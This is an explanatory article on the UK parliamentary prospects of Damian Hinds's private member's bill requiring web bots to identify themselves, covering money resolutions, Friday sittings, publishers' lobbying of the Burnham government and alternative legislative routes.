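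Hinds's register could cause him trouble in committee because it would need funding. If a bill would add significantly to public spending, the committee can't agree the clauses that cause the spending until the Commons passes a money resolution, which only a minister can propose. In December 2017 the Labour MP Afzal Khan won a second reading for a bill on constituency boundaries. The government declined to propose the resolution, so his committee met repeatedly but couldn't start work on the clauses. Ministers who disliked a bot register could block it in the same way without voting against it. Hinds could reduce this risk by dropping the register and keeping only the duty to declare, though a regulator would still need money to enforce that duty.

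A private member's bill also falls if it hasn't passed by the end of the session, because MPs can't carry it over to the next one. Kim Leadbeater came first in the 2024 ballot and got her assisted dying bill through the Commons, but it still ran out of time in the Lords and fell when the session ended in spring 2026. An early election has the same effect, and one ended Hinds's previous attempt to legislate.

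Most ballot bills don't get as far as Leadbeater's. In March 2026, about a year and a half after the draw she won, 13 of the 20 had yet to pass their second reading, by Parallel Parliament's count. Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament* counted 185 bills at that stage in August 2025, including those from outside the ballot, and noted that every government bill since 1986 had passed its second reading.

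The success rate of private members' bills varies a good deal between sessions, largely because the government's attitude to them changes. In 2022–23, an unusually high number, 24, became law, including several on employment rights that ministers supported, such as leave for carers and fairer sharing of tips. Ministers sometimes give a backbencher a bill that officials have already prepared. These "handout" bills are more likely than average to become law, according to the Hansard Society's *Guide to Private Members' Bills* (2022). Hinds's bill doesn't look like a handout, because he is an opposition MP and worked on it with a trade body.

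Ministers could still adopt the bill. They could lend its sponsor government lawyers to draft the text, propose the money resolution and ask their own MPs not to object. None of this would require a day in the government's timetable, so supporting a short, popular bill can be fairly easy. This one would take more work if ministers had to set up a register and choose a regulator to run it.

### The appeals for government support

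Hinds made his case in The House on 27 August, a week before the first of the Fridays and seven weeks before his own. He asked the government to support the proposal and warned that stealth operators would become harder to deal with the longer it waited. He also cited the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which Congress hadn't voted on, as a sign that other countries were paying attention.

His talk of property rights and efficient markets would have suited a Conservative audience, but he needed the support of Labour ministers. In October, news and technology bosses wrote to the Labour Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. They still mentioned the costs to business, but they also described professional journalism as critical to the country's democracy and to its "epistemic security", meaning roughly the public's ability to find out what is true.

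Tobitt reported the letter on 16 October and named the eight signatories from national newspapers. The chief executives were Anna Bateson of Guardian Media Group, Danny Groom of the Daily Mail and Jon Slade of the Financial Times. The publishers were Chris Longcroft of The Times and The Sunday Times and Dominic Carter of The Sun. The editors were Chris Evans of The Daily Telegraph, Geoff Maynard of the Daily and Sunday Express and Neil McIntosh of the Daily Record. The magazine publisher Condé Nast appears to have signed too, along with the technology executives.

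These papers disagree about most things, and some of them usually campaign against Labour governments. Their agreement could make the bill easier for Burnham to support, because no party's newspapers would attack him for it. But publishers have a financial interest in the bill, and the copyright campaign had already shown ministers that publishers could act together. Support from the technology executives might be more persuasive, depending on whether their companies run the bots or are harmed by them.

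The letter argued that much of the debate on AI "fixates on distant, existential risks", while unidentifiable bots were already taking content and imposing costs on businesses. Parliamentary time is scarce, so publishers have some reason to fear that other worries about AI will crowd out theirs. However, a present harm can still be small, or less urgent than a larger future one. Ministers also don't have to choose between the two problems, since a rule requiring bots to identify themselves would not prevent a rule on dangerous AI systems.

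Burnham evidently takes AI's larger risks seriously. PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026), published on 4 December, reported his warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it. That concern may make him more willing to legislate on AI in general, but it doesn't make bots a higher priority for him.

### What happened on 16 October

UK Parliament's record of the bill listed its second reading for Friday 16 October, the third of the session's 13 Fridays. What happened that day is unconfirmed. Tobitt's article, published online that afternoon, said only that the second reading "was due", and no news report of a debate, an objection or a new date seems to have appeared by early December.

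Hinds may well have postponed the second reading. A bill needs a published text before MPs can debate it at second reading, and his still doesn't appear to have one. A sponsor can postpone a second reading but not bring it forward, and a delay would give Hinds and the NMA more time to write the clauses and talk to ministers. Alternatively, MPs may have run out of time or somebody may have objected. A successful second reading seems least likely, because the campaign would surely have publicised it.

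Three more private members' Fridays, on 13 November, 27 November and 4 December, have passed since then. If the bill still needs its second reading, the next opportunity is 15 January 2027, the last Friday before bills at later stages take priority. Hinds would then have nine weeks to get it through committee, report stage and third reading by 19 March, the last Friday the Commons has set aside for private members' bills. The Lords would also have to pass it before the session ends, probably in the spring. A short bill could get through in that time with government support, but probably not if ministers merely tolerated it.

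### What the government has said

The government doesn't seem to have taken a public position on the bill. Out-Law asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology whether ministers backed it, and described the answer as central to the bill's chances, but no reply appears to be public. Burnham doesn't appear to have answered the October letter publicly either. Ministers may have said more in private, or in written answers to MPs that the press didn't notice.

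The March report on copyright is still the best guide to the government's thinking. In it, the government preferred to try voluntary best practice first, which suggests it was in no hurry to impose a legal duty. But the report was written three months before the bill and under a different prime minister. The government hasn't announced a disclosure law of its own.

The government has said more about another AI proposal. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Labour MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Publishers haven't received a refusal, but government silence can have much the same effect on a private member's bill, which may need ministers to act before it can progress.

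### Other ways to make it law

Tobitt pointed out that Burnham could introduce a similar bill himself. A government bill doesn't rely on the Friday sittings used for private members' bills, and one MP shouting "Object" can't block it. Officials could also consult bot operators, libraries and researchers before drafting it. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns* (2026) argues that assisted dying deserves more than the private members' bill system can offer. A bot register raises much less serious moral questions, but it would also benefit from careful preparation because it relies heavily on technical definitions of an operator and the software it runs.

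Governments sometimes take over a backbencher's idea. In June 2018 the Conservative MP Christopher Chope objected to a bill from the Liberal Democrat Wera Hobhouse that would have made it a specific crime to take photographs under someone's clothing. After an outcry, ministers introduced their own bill within a week, and it became law the following year. But the government had already supported Hobhouse's bill, and the public understood the offence immediately. An objection to a bill about user agents probably wouldn't cause the same anger.

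A wider AI bill could also include a duty on bots. On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee was concerned with human rights, not publishers' income, but such a regulator would be well placed to keep Hinds's register. The government was due to respond by 14 November but hadn't by 1 December, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), so publishers can't count on a bill soon.

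The remaining route is to amend a government bill already going through Parliament. The amendment has to be relevant to the bill's subject, so a bill on data, cyber security or consumer protection might be suitable. The House of Lords is usually the better place to try, because the government has no majority there and peers can get almost any relevant amendment debated. An amendment can also be much shorter than a full bill. A single clause could require bots to identify themselves and let ministers set the format and exemptions later in regulations.

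Beeban Kidron's record shows how much this route still depends on ministers' support. The Hansard Society's podcast interview *Beeban Kidron on how Parliament regulates Big Tech* covers her campaigns on children's online safety and copyright. In 2017 she proposed an amendment to a data protection bill to require online services to follow design standards for children. The government accepted the idea, and the standards became a statutory code. In 2025 the government opposed her clause on crawlers, and MPs removed it.
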